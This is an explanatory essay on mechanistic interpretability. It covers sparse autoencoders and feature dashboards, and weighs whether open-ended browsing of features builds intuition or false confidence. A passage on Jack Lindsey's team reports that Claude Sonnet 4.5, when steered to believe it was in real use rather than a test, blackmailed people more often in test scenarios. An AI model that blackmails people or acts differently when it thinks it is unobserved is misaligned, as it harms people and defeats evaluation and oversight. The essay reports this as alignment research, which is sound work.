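# Open-Ended Browsing of Model Features: Does It Build Intuition or False Understanding?

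## What a feature dashboard shows and how researchers browse it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Developers design a language model's training process, but training sets the model's internal numbers, which come with no explanation of what they mean. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compare the work to taking apart an unfamiliar engine, because researchers break the network into components, guess what each one does, and test the guesses.

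A feature dashboard is a web page about one component of a model. It shows the passages of text that activate the component most, some statistics and a short label. Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts dashboards, lets visitors search across 50 million components. Researchers often read dashboards for hours without starting from a specific question, and they disagree about what this reading is good for.

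### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron is one unit in a hidden layer of the network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given token. When the number is above zero, researchers say the neuron fires. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages where the neuron fires most strongly.

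The passages that activate a single neuron often have nothing in common. In the small language model that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) examined, one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) points out that these neurons make it hard to give a short description of what a network is doing.

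The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a pattern of activation across many neurons. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are almost at right angles, and concepts stored along these interfere with each other only a little. This works if most concepts are absent from most passages, so that few interfere at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. If the hypothesis is right, a single neuron would look muddled because it takes part in many directions, but in late 2026 researchers were again disputing how well this explanation fits the neurons of real language models.

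Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also found them in models trained without superposition, and they explain why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must handle four equally common concepts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one concept only, the model gets that case right and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the concepts, the model always guesses between two words and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

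If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to recover the directions without knowing them beforehand. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that they train for this purpose on the activations of the first. Call the list of activations in one layer, for one token, x. The SAE turns x into a much longer list f and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

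W_e and W_d are matrices of learned weights, b_e and b_d are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature. The matching column of W_d is that feature's direction, so x′ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a fixed offset. Training looks for the weights that minimise

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_M)

where M is the number of features. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which charges the SAE for every bit of feature strength it uses, at a price λ that the researcher sets. (Implementations also control the length of the columns of W_d, since otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking f and stretching the directions.) The penalty pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from a handful of dictionary entries, and the hope is that this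 handful matches what the passage is about. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, say openly that the loss is only a proxy for the interpretability they want.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. Up to about a third of that variance may therefore not appear on any dashboard.

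### The parts of a dashboard

Feature 8970 of an SAE that Adam Karvonen trained on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has an ordinary page on Neuronpedia. The SAE has about 65,000 features and takes its input from layer 32 of the model. It uses a cap on the number of active features instead of a sparsity penalty. The cap applies to a whole batch of inputs, as in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, so one input can use more features than another. The feature's label is "clamping".

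A language model wrote that label. Neuronpedia's settings for this kind of automated label give the labelling model 24 tokens around each of the feature's strongest activations and the ten output words the feature promotes most. They don't include weak activations or passages where the feature did not activate. The label "clamping" also doesn't specify whether the feature concerns a carpenter's clamp, a surgeon's clamp, or the programming operation that keeps a number within limits. Other labels are worse. Feature 52000 of the same SAE is labelled "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle", and a feature of Google's Gemma 2 model has two labels from two labelling models, one about numeric values in technical specifications and the other about XML tags. Even a label that seems clear can mislead, so an experienced reader also reads the passages.

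The top-activating examples are the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, with each token shaded by the strength of its activation. For the best-known feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they include snippets such as a traveller hoping to reach the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset, so a reader can quickly guess that the feature represents the bridge. The list omits weak activations, and Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when someone reads only the top examples. It also omits text on which the feature should fire but doesn't. Their feature for Arabic script did not fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature fired, and the top examples could not have shown this.

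A histogram of activation strengths partly makes up for the missing weak examples by showing how often the feature fires at each strength, but researchers have to inspect the weak firings to learn what they are about. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic feature. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The latter share rose from 25% among the weakest activations to 98% among the strong ones. They argue that strong activations matter more because they affect the output more. This follows directly in their one-layer model, but they concede that the argument is looser for bigger models.

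The page also lists the output words that the feature promotes and suppresses. The list comes from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last layer into scores for possible next words. On the "clamping" page the result looks like noise: the top promoted entries are fragments such as "alore", "inator" and "eworthy", at about +0.09, and the most suppressed ones sit at about −0.10. A feature in another SAE promotes "Dashboard", "dashboard", "dashboards" and "DASH", with weights of up to 2.17. The important difference is that these words belong together, not that their weights are larger, because weights from different models are not on one scale. A feature with a noisy list may still affect the output, because the multiplication skips the layers between the feature and the output, and a feature in the middle of a network may act mainly through those layers.

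The dashboard then lists similar features, ranked by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite farther away and the Isle of Skye farther still. Which features appear nearby depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so any one feature may not be a natural unit of the model.

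Everything on a dashboard depends on the text run through the model to make it, and readers easily overlook the line that names this text. The dashboard for "clamping" uses 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens. With an activation density of 0.015%, the feature would fire on about 315 of those tokens. The passages come from a public collection whose compilers, according to Hugging Face's *Pile Uncopyrighted* page, removed two sets of books, two sets of subtitles and a large set of web text for copyright reasons. A feature that fires mostly on dialogue in novels could therefore look like a feature for something else. Passages of 128 tokens also cannot reveal a feature that depends on something a thousand tokens back. Another Neuronpedia page, for a feature of Gemma 3, uses about 122 million tokens of chat, nearly sixty times as much text.

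### A browsing session

A researcher starts by opening a feature's page, often at random, and guessing the feature's meaning from the examples. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide, they can then test the guess by typing their own text into the page and seeing where the feature fires, although the site does not offer this for Qwen3-32B.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes how a few quick tests of this kind ruled out three plausible guesses about what a feature detects. The feature fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions, so it did not detect typos in general. It did fire on a division by zero and on a function that received an invalid number, so it was not limited to typos in code. The researchers concluded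 that it responds to a broad variety of errors in code, but noted that they had not shown it to cover every kind.

Typing in text tests only what makes a feature fire. To find out what the feature does, researchers use steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. When the team held the code-error feature at three times its usual maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they set the feature to a large negative value, the model gave the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug.

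The reader then moves through the list of similar features. For instance, the same researchers found features about balancing trade-offs and legal conflict near one for inner conflict, and a group about reluctance and guilt farther away. A session can grow to several hours as the reader goes from one page to the next.

### Browsing, searching and probing

In open-ended browsing, a researcher starts without a set question, task or prediction. Neuronpedia has a button that opens a random feature, and Bricken and colleagues wrote that the best way to get a sense of their features was "simply to browse the interface". In directed search, a researcher looks only at features that rank high for a query or in a comparison between two datasets or models. The code-error session falls between the two, since the team had chosen code as a topic but had no particular feature in mind.

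The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 12 million features that ever fired, too many to read, so the team relied mostly on directed search. The simplest search runs a single prompt and ranks features by how strongly they fire on it. A stricter one keeps only features that fire on every prompt in a set about the topic and on none in a contrasting set. Attribution ranks features by their estimated effect on a particular output word. What a researcher finds can depend on the ranking. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which requires the model to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, to California, to Sacramento. The Lakers feature ranked 70th and the California feature 97th by activation strength, but both ranked in the top five by attribution. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts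 the method found nothing of interest.

A query can fail, because the top-ranked features may not answer the researcher's question. Browsing has no comparable way to fail unless the reader adds a test. This difference also matters when interpreting the evidence for SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are weak at acting on concepts a researcher can already name and strong at discovering concepts nobody specified. One of their examples is asking which concepts predict whether people click on a headline. The answer is unknown but the question is fixed, so success at that task supports directed search and provides little evidence about reading dashboards at random.

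The standard tool for detecting a concept that a researcher can name is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The researcher collects examples with and without the concept, and the probe learns one direction that separates them. This requires labelled examples for each concept, but no dictionary or dashboards. A probe is often the baseline for an SAE, meaning the simpler or less resource-intensive method that a new method must beat to show that it is useful. In steering, the baseline may be just a prompt that asks for the behaviour.

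Researchers can check for a different mistake with a null model, a version of the system with the learned structure removed. It shows what their method reports when there is nothing to find. Bricken and colleagues made one by shuffling the weights of their language model, then trained an SAE on it. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. If the shuffled model had produced pages as convincing as the real model's, a convincing page would not have been evidence of anything the model had learned.

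### Three positions

Some researchers hold that reading dashboards without a plan trains judgment and reveals structure nobody would have thought to look for. Critics reply that it makes researchers confident in feature explanations that fail when tested. Others prefer to start from a concrete task and look inside the model only where that helps, because they think this is a better use of the time.

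## The case that browsing builds intuition and comes before theory

*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a short essay by Olah and Jermyn that Anthropic published in March 2024, gives the fullest defence of looking before measuring. Olah and Jermyn also worked on *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their essay defends qualitative research in general and doesn't discuss opening dashboards at random, but much of its reasoning applies to that too.

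### Observation before measurement

Olah and Jermyn argue that new sciences usually begin with description and turn to numbers later. Microscopists discovered cells long before cancer researchers counted white blood cells. The study of spectral lines became properly quantitative only when Niels Bohr connected the lines to the orbits of electrons. Olah and Jermyn place interpretability at the descriptive stage because researchers still dispute whether "feature" is the right concept for describing a model.

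One of the essay's arguments is that a single number can hide important differences. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, but look completely different when plotted. Another argument is that researchers may not have thought of the right explanation yet. A physicist who tests general relativity against one rival theory can look for a measurement on which the two differ. A physicist of the 1800s who wanted to explain the Sun's energy could not have set up such a test, because nobody had thought of nuclear reactions. The essay claims that interpretability is closer to the second case, and that a single number carries too little information to suggest a hypothesis that researchers aren't already considering.

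The essay also warns against carefully measuring the wrong thing. A paper may report a metric with error bars and claim that it tracks some property of interest, although nobody has checked that it does. Anthropic's team made a version of this mistake when it tried a different, tanh-based sparsity penalty for SAEs. The summary statistics looked promising, and the team didn't discover that they were misleading until someone read the features.

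Bricken and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023. They hoped the best SAE would be the one that minimised the combined information in the SAE and its data. That quantity generally didn't match how interpretable the features looked, so they used a combination of signals instead, including reading features by hand. They wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment.

Both episodes are good evidence that researchers should read features before trusting a score. They are weaker evidence for open-ended browsing, because the people reading had a specific question, whether the SAE had produced anything sensible.

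Olah and Jermyn think researchers lean so heavily on summary statistics partly because of the tools available. A line plot works in almost every science, but it needs one number per point. Showing thousands of text passages with their activations takes purpose-built interactive pages, which they compare to the custom glassware early chemists had to make. Statistics are also easier to defend to other scientists. Olah and Jermyn want researchers to keep returning to the raw observations without giving up quantitative work, though they concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with such observations.

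### The signal of structure

That concession calls for some way to tell a real observation from a mirage. Olah and Jermyn propose what they call the signal of structure. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. A researcher observes an intricate pattern that nobody predicted.
2. The pattern is far too complex to have arisen by chance.
3. Neither the instrument nor anything else involved in the observation could have supplied the pattern.
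4. Therefore the pattern reflects some structure in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet.

Some observations are too structured to be artifacts of the instrument, such as the cells Robert Hooke drew. A flaw in a microscope lens can cause a flare or a distortion, but it can't produce rows of small chambers. Similarly, InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has neurons that respond to curves. The weights connecting these neurons form a pattern too orderly to be noise, although people may disagree about what it means.

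The essay describes the signal of structure as an informal relative of statistical significance. A significance test checks whether the data fit a null hypothesis, preferably with the alternative written down in advance. With the signal of structure, a researcher can reject noise without specifying an alternative, because the pattern is far beyond anything chance would produce. For the same reason, the argument can hold even when the examples are cherry-picked. Even if Hooke looked at hundreds of dull objects before he saw cells, the cells were still there.

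The argument fails if the pattern has an ordinary explanation. The essay gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Some of these maps look strikingly detailed, but most of the detail comes from the original picture, so it is unclear whether they reveal anything about the network. Such a map may still be informative, but showing that requires a separate argument or experiment.

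Feature dashboards can have the same problem, because a dashboard combines a language model and an SAE with a large body of text, which has its own structure. If a page shows twenty passages in Arabic script, some of the pattern comes from written Arabic rather than from the model. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE's features mix properties of the data with properties of the model, which is why they also trained an SAE on a model with shuffled weights.

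They also trained a second language model on the same data from a different random starting point, and found each feature's closest match in it. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons. This makes it unlikely that the features are accidents of one training run. They could still come from the text, since both models learned from the same text and the same kind of SAE produced both dictionaries.

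The other, stronger reply is that an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them afterwards. If the Arabic feature also makes Arabic characters more likely in the output, that match did not come from the SAE's training. Bricken and colleagues tested this more widely by having a language model predict, from a feature's label, which output tokens the feature promotes. Half the tokens were ones it did promote and half were random. The language model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. So what a feature responds to does match what it promotes on average, but loosely enough that many individual labels could be wrong.

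Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that some structure exists. A striking pattern on a feature's page is evidence of that structure, but it doesn't support any particular label, such as "this feature represents deception."

### What "intuition" could mean

People who say that browsing builds intuition may mean that reading many dashboards makes a researcher better at guessing which hypotheses are worth testing. They may mean that browsing reveals kinds of features nobody had named, or that it exposes faults in the SAE and the tools around it. Only the first claim is about the researcher's judgment, since a beginner could in principle stumble on a new kind of feature or a fault too.

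Anthropic's papers of 2023 and 2024 contain examples of all three. The papers are dated, since they describe a tiny research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic changed its research priorities in 2026. But they are still unusually detailed records of people reading features. For the 2023 paper, Anthropic held a "Feature Party" where colleagues from outside the project helped explore the SAE's features.

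#### Better hypotheses

Before 2023, the Anthropic team pictured features as directions that repel one another and end up roughly evenly spaced. When Bricken and colleagues read the features of their one-layer model, some looked like bugs. One feature in a small SAE fired on every word beginning with the token "P" and on nothing else. This was odd because the model could learn what usually follows a given token without using its hidden neurons. Several other features seemed redundant with one another.

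The team guessed that both oddities had one cause, which they called feature splitting. The model might have many features for "P" in different contexts, and an SAE with too few dictionary entries would merge them into one. A larger SAE should then separate them, and it did. The number of features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, also grew with the dictionary, from one in an SAE with 512 features to three with 4,096 and many more with 16,384. Related features also pointed in similar directions. The team dropped the idea that features are evenly spaced and suggested that they cluster because they have similar effects on the output.

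*Scaling Monosemanticity* has a smaller example. While looking at features that fire on computer code, the researchers noticed one that fired on the names of functions that add numbers. They guessed that it represented addition itself and not any particular name or symbol. If so, the feature should also fire on a function that contains no addition but calls another function that adds, and it did. They then set the feature to five times its maximum while the model read a function that multiplies. When asked for the result with inputs 1 and 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

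In both cases, reading led to a guess, and the guess led to a prediction that could have failed. We can't learn from the papers how often this happens, because an account written afterwards will mostly describe the hunches that proved right. Without the wrong ones, we can't tell whether experienced browsers guess better than anyone else.

#### Kinds of feature nobody had named

Two of the three base64 features were fairly easy to explain. One responded mainly to letters and the other to single digits. The digit feature predicted that the next token would not be a digit, because the tokenizer normally joins two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit standing alone is usually followed by something else.

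The third feature fired on some base64 strings but not others, with no obvious rule. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces encoded in base64. They decoded the feature's top examples and found stretches of readable characters, while the top examples of the other two features contained none. A model with one layer and 512 neurons had learned to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to build a probe for that distinction.

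*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a group of features, found by manual inspection, that fire on a particular position in a list, whatever the list contains. The paper also cites a case from outside Anthropic that shows how naming a concept in advance can mislead researchers. Researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello first looked for directions meaning "black piece here" and "white piece here", but the model turned out to track whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The paper points out that a search using an SAE would not have started from that wrong assumption.

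However, an unexpected kind of feature may come from the SAE rather than the model. In one large SAE, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. They had not expected this and offered two explanations. The model may keep a separate direction for "the" in physics because that lets it predict the next word more sharply than adding a "the" direction and a physics direction would. Or the sparsity penalty may have produced the split, since using one specific feature is penalized less than using two general ones. They thought the model was at least partly responsible, but reading the dashboards could not settle the question.

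#### Faults in the tools

Of the 4,096 features in the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Plots of firing frequency for their SAEs often showed two groups of features, one rarer than the other. The team could not tell from the plots whether the rare features were valuable, but they could tell by reading them. Almost all the features in the more frequent group made sense, while almost none in the rare group did. The team concluded that the rare group was probably a by-product of SAE training rather than a property of the language model.

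Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work and whose comments appear with the paper, found a similar group in a different one-layer model, where it made up more than half of his features. Nearly all the features in the group detected the same direction in the activations, and a single input activated 95% of them. The direction appeared again when he changed the random seed, which suggested to him that it was a property of the model after all, but he could not work out what it meant. Browsing had helped to reveal a problem but could not identify its cause.

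Reading also exposed a weakness in automated scoring, which rates a label by how well another model can use it to predict activations. The median score was higher for features from the shuffled model than for features from the real one, largely because a feature that fires on one fixed token is very easy to predict.

In the example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers wanted to know how complete the dictionary was. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. They then checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how common it was in the training text. As a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features.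 The researchers found the gap by searching for named concepts, so this is more an example of directed search than of browsing. But it follows the sequence Olah and Jermyn recommend, in which researchers observe something first and use it to decide what to measure.

### How Jack Lindsey's team explores

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mostly advises against curiosity-led work. The team urges researchers to ground their projects in proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. But the post also describes the curiosity-led approach of Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic.

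Lindsey's team starts from an interesting question or a strange behaviour and, in the post's words, will "mess around". They look at features, train probes, steer the model, and write the opening words of its answer to see how it continues. They follow whatever looks promising until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

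One project began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards thinking that it was in real use and not in a test. The steered model blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios. The post explains that the blackmail rate, though objective, would have been a bad target because researchers could find the direction that caused the most blackmail without learning anything about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The obvious substitute was to stop the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but this was too easy to achieve. Several directions did it completely without changing the blackmail rate, so the team had to keep exploring to find out what the directions were doing.

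The other project started with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. Christina Lu led it under Lindsey's supervision. The team tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the main axis of variation in their data seemed to measure how much the model was acting as an assistant. This gave them their first tasks to test, such as whether holding the model at the assistant end of the axis made it harder to trick into breaking its rules. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the project might have gone nowhere if the team had looked for proxy tasks at the start.

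These projects support exploration without a fixed task. They provide little evidence about reading dashboards with no question at all, because each project began with a question and used features as one tool among several.

The post gives two reasons why the approach suits this team. The first is that its members are among the first people to look inside each new Anthropic model, and they can read private data such as transcripts from training. Because hardly anyone has examined this material, almost any line of enquiry has a good chance of finding something, so the team has less need to set deadlines or abandon ideas quickly. The second is that the team has what the post calls great research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. The DeepMind authors expect that few of their readers are in the same position. For example, a student browsing the features of a public model that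 thousands of people have already studied lacks the fresh material and probably the research taste.

People might acquire the taste by browsing, but the post advises researchers whose explorations keep producing nothing to switch to focused projects for a while, because the skills they learn there will make later exploration more productive. If that is right, intuition comes at least partly from work on tasks where people can find out when they are wrong.

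### The missing measurement

An obvious objection is that nobody seems to have measured whether browsing improves a researcher's later choices. The essay, the two Anthropic papers and the DeepMind post report no such measurement. The closest is an exercise in which Jermyn scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. On a scale that went up to 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. But the exercise used Jermyn's judgment to measure the features and didn't test the judgment itself.

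The remaining evidence is testimony, and it is mixed. Lindsey's team credits its results to exploring freely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that reading training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's models, was much less productive until the researchers had a goal in mind. Neither team had a comparison group, and the success of Lindsey's team could be due as much to its access as to its method.

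In a proper test, some researchers would spend a few days browsing a model's features while others spent the same time on a set task. Both groups would then predict the results of experiments on features neither had seen, or choose which of several projects to pursue, and someone would compare how well they did.

The objection is stronger against the claim that browsing trains judgment than against the specific findings browsing has produced. The feature for encoded text exists however the team found it, and the cluster of meaningless features was a real problem whether or not reading it improved anyone's judgment. Each of these findings can be checked separately. The claim about judgment concerns people rather than features, and so far the evidence for it is the testimony of researchers who enjoy browsing and are good at it.

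## The case that browsing produces false understanding

Researchers who browse features often feel afterwards that they understand the model better. Sceptics argue that these researchers would feel this way even if they had learned nothing, because browsing raises their confidence at several points and gives them few chances to discover a mistake.

### How a wrong reading takes hold

Suppose a feature fires on all kinds of apologies, but most strongly on railway companies' notices about late trains. A researcher opens its dashboard, finds twenty passages about late trains, and concludes that the feature represents late trains.

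The mistake starts with the choice of passages. The "clamping" feature of Qwen3-32B would fire on about 315 tokens of its dashboard's text, so a reader who saw only the twenty strongest activations would have seen about 6% of them. In the railway case, the other 94% might include a bank's letter about a lost card and a child's note to a teacher. The reader is unlikely to notice that these are missing, because twenty passages that agree with one another look like plenty of evidence. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that such displays encourage people to assume that the examples are typical of a neuron's behavior and that the neuron handles a clearly defined part of the network's task.

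The reader has to supply the theme that connects the passages. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy case to show why a theme can fit every example and still be wrong. In the training data of an imaginary translation model, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article "el". The neuron might detect doctors or men, and every example fits both readings. If it detects doctors, the model is biased because it infers gender from profession, but if it detects men, the model only uses the gender given in the sentence. A sentence about a male plumber would distinguish the two readings, but the data contain none.

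A theme may also make exceptions harder to notice. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes New York University professor Bob Rehder, who writes that explaining leads learners to search for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions. If one of the twenty passages were an apology for a cancelled concert, a reader who already had trains in mind might dismiss it as noise.

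A label then makes the guess look like a fact. The next visitor reads "late trains" before the passages, which then seem to confirm it. An automated label that agrees with the human reader's adds less support than it appears to, because the labelling model usually works from the same few snippets that activate the feature strongly.

Researchers also share the striking feature pages and close the dull ones, so the pages they share can include patterns that arose by chance. If one page in a thousand showed a tidy pattern unrelated to anything the model computes, an SAE with 65,000 features would have about 65 such pages. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the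 emotions in the pictures. They had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

The paper repeats the error on purpose with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. It correlates the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each review was positive, and some of the correlations pass the usual threshold for significance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. Someone browsing can't make that correction, because it depends on the number of comparisons and nobody keeps count of the pages they looked at and closed. The paper also cites harder cases that no such correction would fix, including SAEs that found apparently interpretable features in models with random weights.

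Olah and Jermyn respond to the worry about cherry-picking by arguing that some patterns are too intricate to be chance. This argument works for the cells Hooke saw under his microscope, but it works less well for twenty passages on one topic, because that pattern is much simpler and can come from the text rather than the model.

By this point the reader has a theme, a label and perhaps the agreement of colleagues, but has seen little that could have counted against the theme. The more often a page would look tidy even if the theme were wrong, the less its tidiness should raise the reader's confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the page looks tidy 95% of the time when the theme is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A reader who started at 50% confidence should then rise to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. Sceptics argue that readers' confidence rises much more than that.

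This criticism applies to reading a dashboard, but not to everything else a researcher can do with it. If the site lets readers enter their own text, they can try an apology that doesn't mention a train and see at once that the theme is wrong.

### Experiments on overconfidence

Psychologists call it the illusion of explanatory depth when people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism,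 read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms such as zippers more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. If taking any test simply made people more modest, their ratings should have fallen about as much for capitals as for zippers.

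Participants discovered the gap when they had to write the explanation. Someone can read dashboards all day without having to do anything similar. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce that result, partly because "How does this work?" can mean either. A dashboard doesn't show how earlier layers compute the feature or how later layers use it, but a reader could easily come away feeling that they understood part of the mechanism.

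How far this applies to interpretability researchers is uncertain. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that other studies have found the illusion in experts as well as novices. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophy paper, argues that scientists' thinking may suffer from it too. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the illusion may grow when people can easily get explanations from a search engine or an AI, especially if they overestimate the source's knowledge. Automated labels give researchers this kind of easy explanation.

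However, most people have used zippers all their lives without needing to explain one, whereas interpretability researchers know their subject is poorly understood and have colleagues who will question them. The experiment also shows shallow understanding more than false understanding, since nobody in it was wrong about what a zipper does.

#### Data scientists and their charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the case of dashboards. It tested whether data scientists could use two popular explanation tools to find problems in a model. One tool displays a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, such as age or education. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

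Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each worked with one of the tools on a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Only four of the eleven noticed anything odd about this. One participant saw the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

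On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The average of 2.5 also overstates their performance, since most of the successes came from two general questions, such as whether a model built on data from 1994 would still work. The other four problems were flaws in the data that the charts could expose, and the eleven participants spotted them in 11 of 44 chances.

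The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, so they were not accepting the charts uncritically. But they rated the explanations as just as reasonable as the other group did, and were just as willing to deploy the model. Few people in either group understood the charts. Each type of chart had an axis showing a score, but at most 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score meant, and around half got it completely wrong.

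Some results are more encouraging for experts. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Confidence also correlated moderately with accuracy (0.49). Experience did less to make people doubt the explanations. The correlation was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation, although Kaur and colleagues call the relationship strong. One participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts.

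The study used tables of census data and a single session of about an hour or less, and most participants used tools that other people had built. A researcher who trains SAEs knows what the numbers on a dashboard mean, so misreading the axes is probably the mistake they are least likely to repeat. They seem more likely to repeat the habit of finding a reason for a strange result when they should check it. One participant found it hard to judge what the tool was showing without a hypothesis, a problem that also applies to open-ended browsing.

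Researchers have tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's answers. Leavitt and Morcos describe one study in which the maps did not improve people's predictions and another in which they helped only slightly. These experiments compared people's impressions with what the network did, a comparison that browsing usually lacks.

### From misleading pages to a misguided field

Leavitt and Morcos make the general case against trusting intuition about neural networks. Their first example is the bell curve. In one or two dimensions, most points drawn from it lie near the centre, but the typical distance from the centre grows as the square root of the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, nearly every point lies about 100 units out, in a shell only a few units thick, whereas people naturally expect most points to stay near the centre. A model's activations also have thousands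 of dimensions, so researchers' mental pictures of them may be wrong in similar ways.

As a remedy, Leavitt and Morcos propose turning an intuition into a hypothesis that could fail, and they show how to do it in stages. "Neurons that respond to one kind of thing are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. "If such neurons matter, we should find some" is testable but weak, because a neuron can exist without mattering. A better hypothesis predicts that removing these neurons will make the network less accurate. The strongest predicts how much accuracy will fall, on which inputs, and whether removing a direction spread across many neurons would do more damage.

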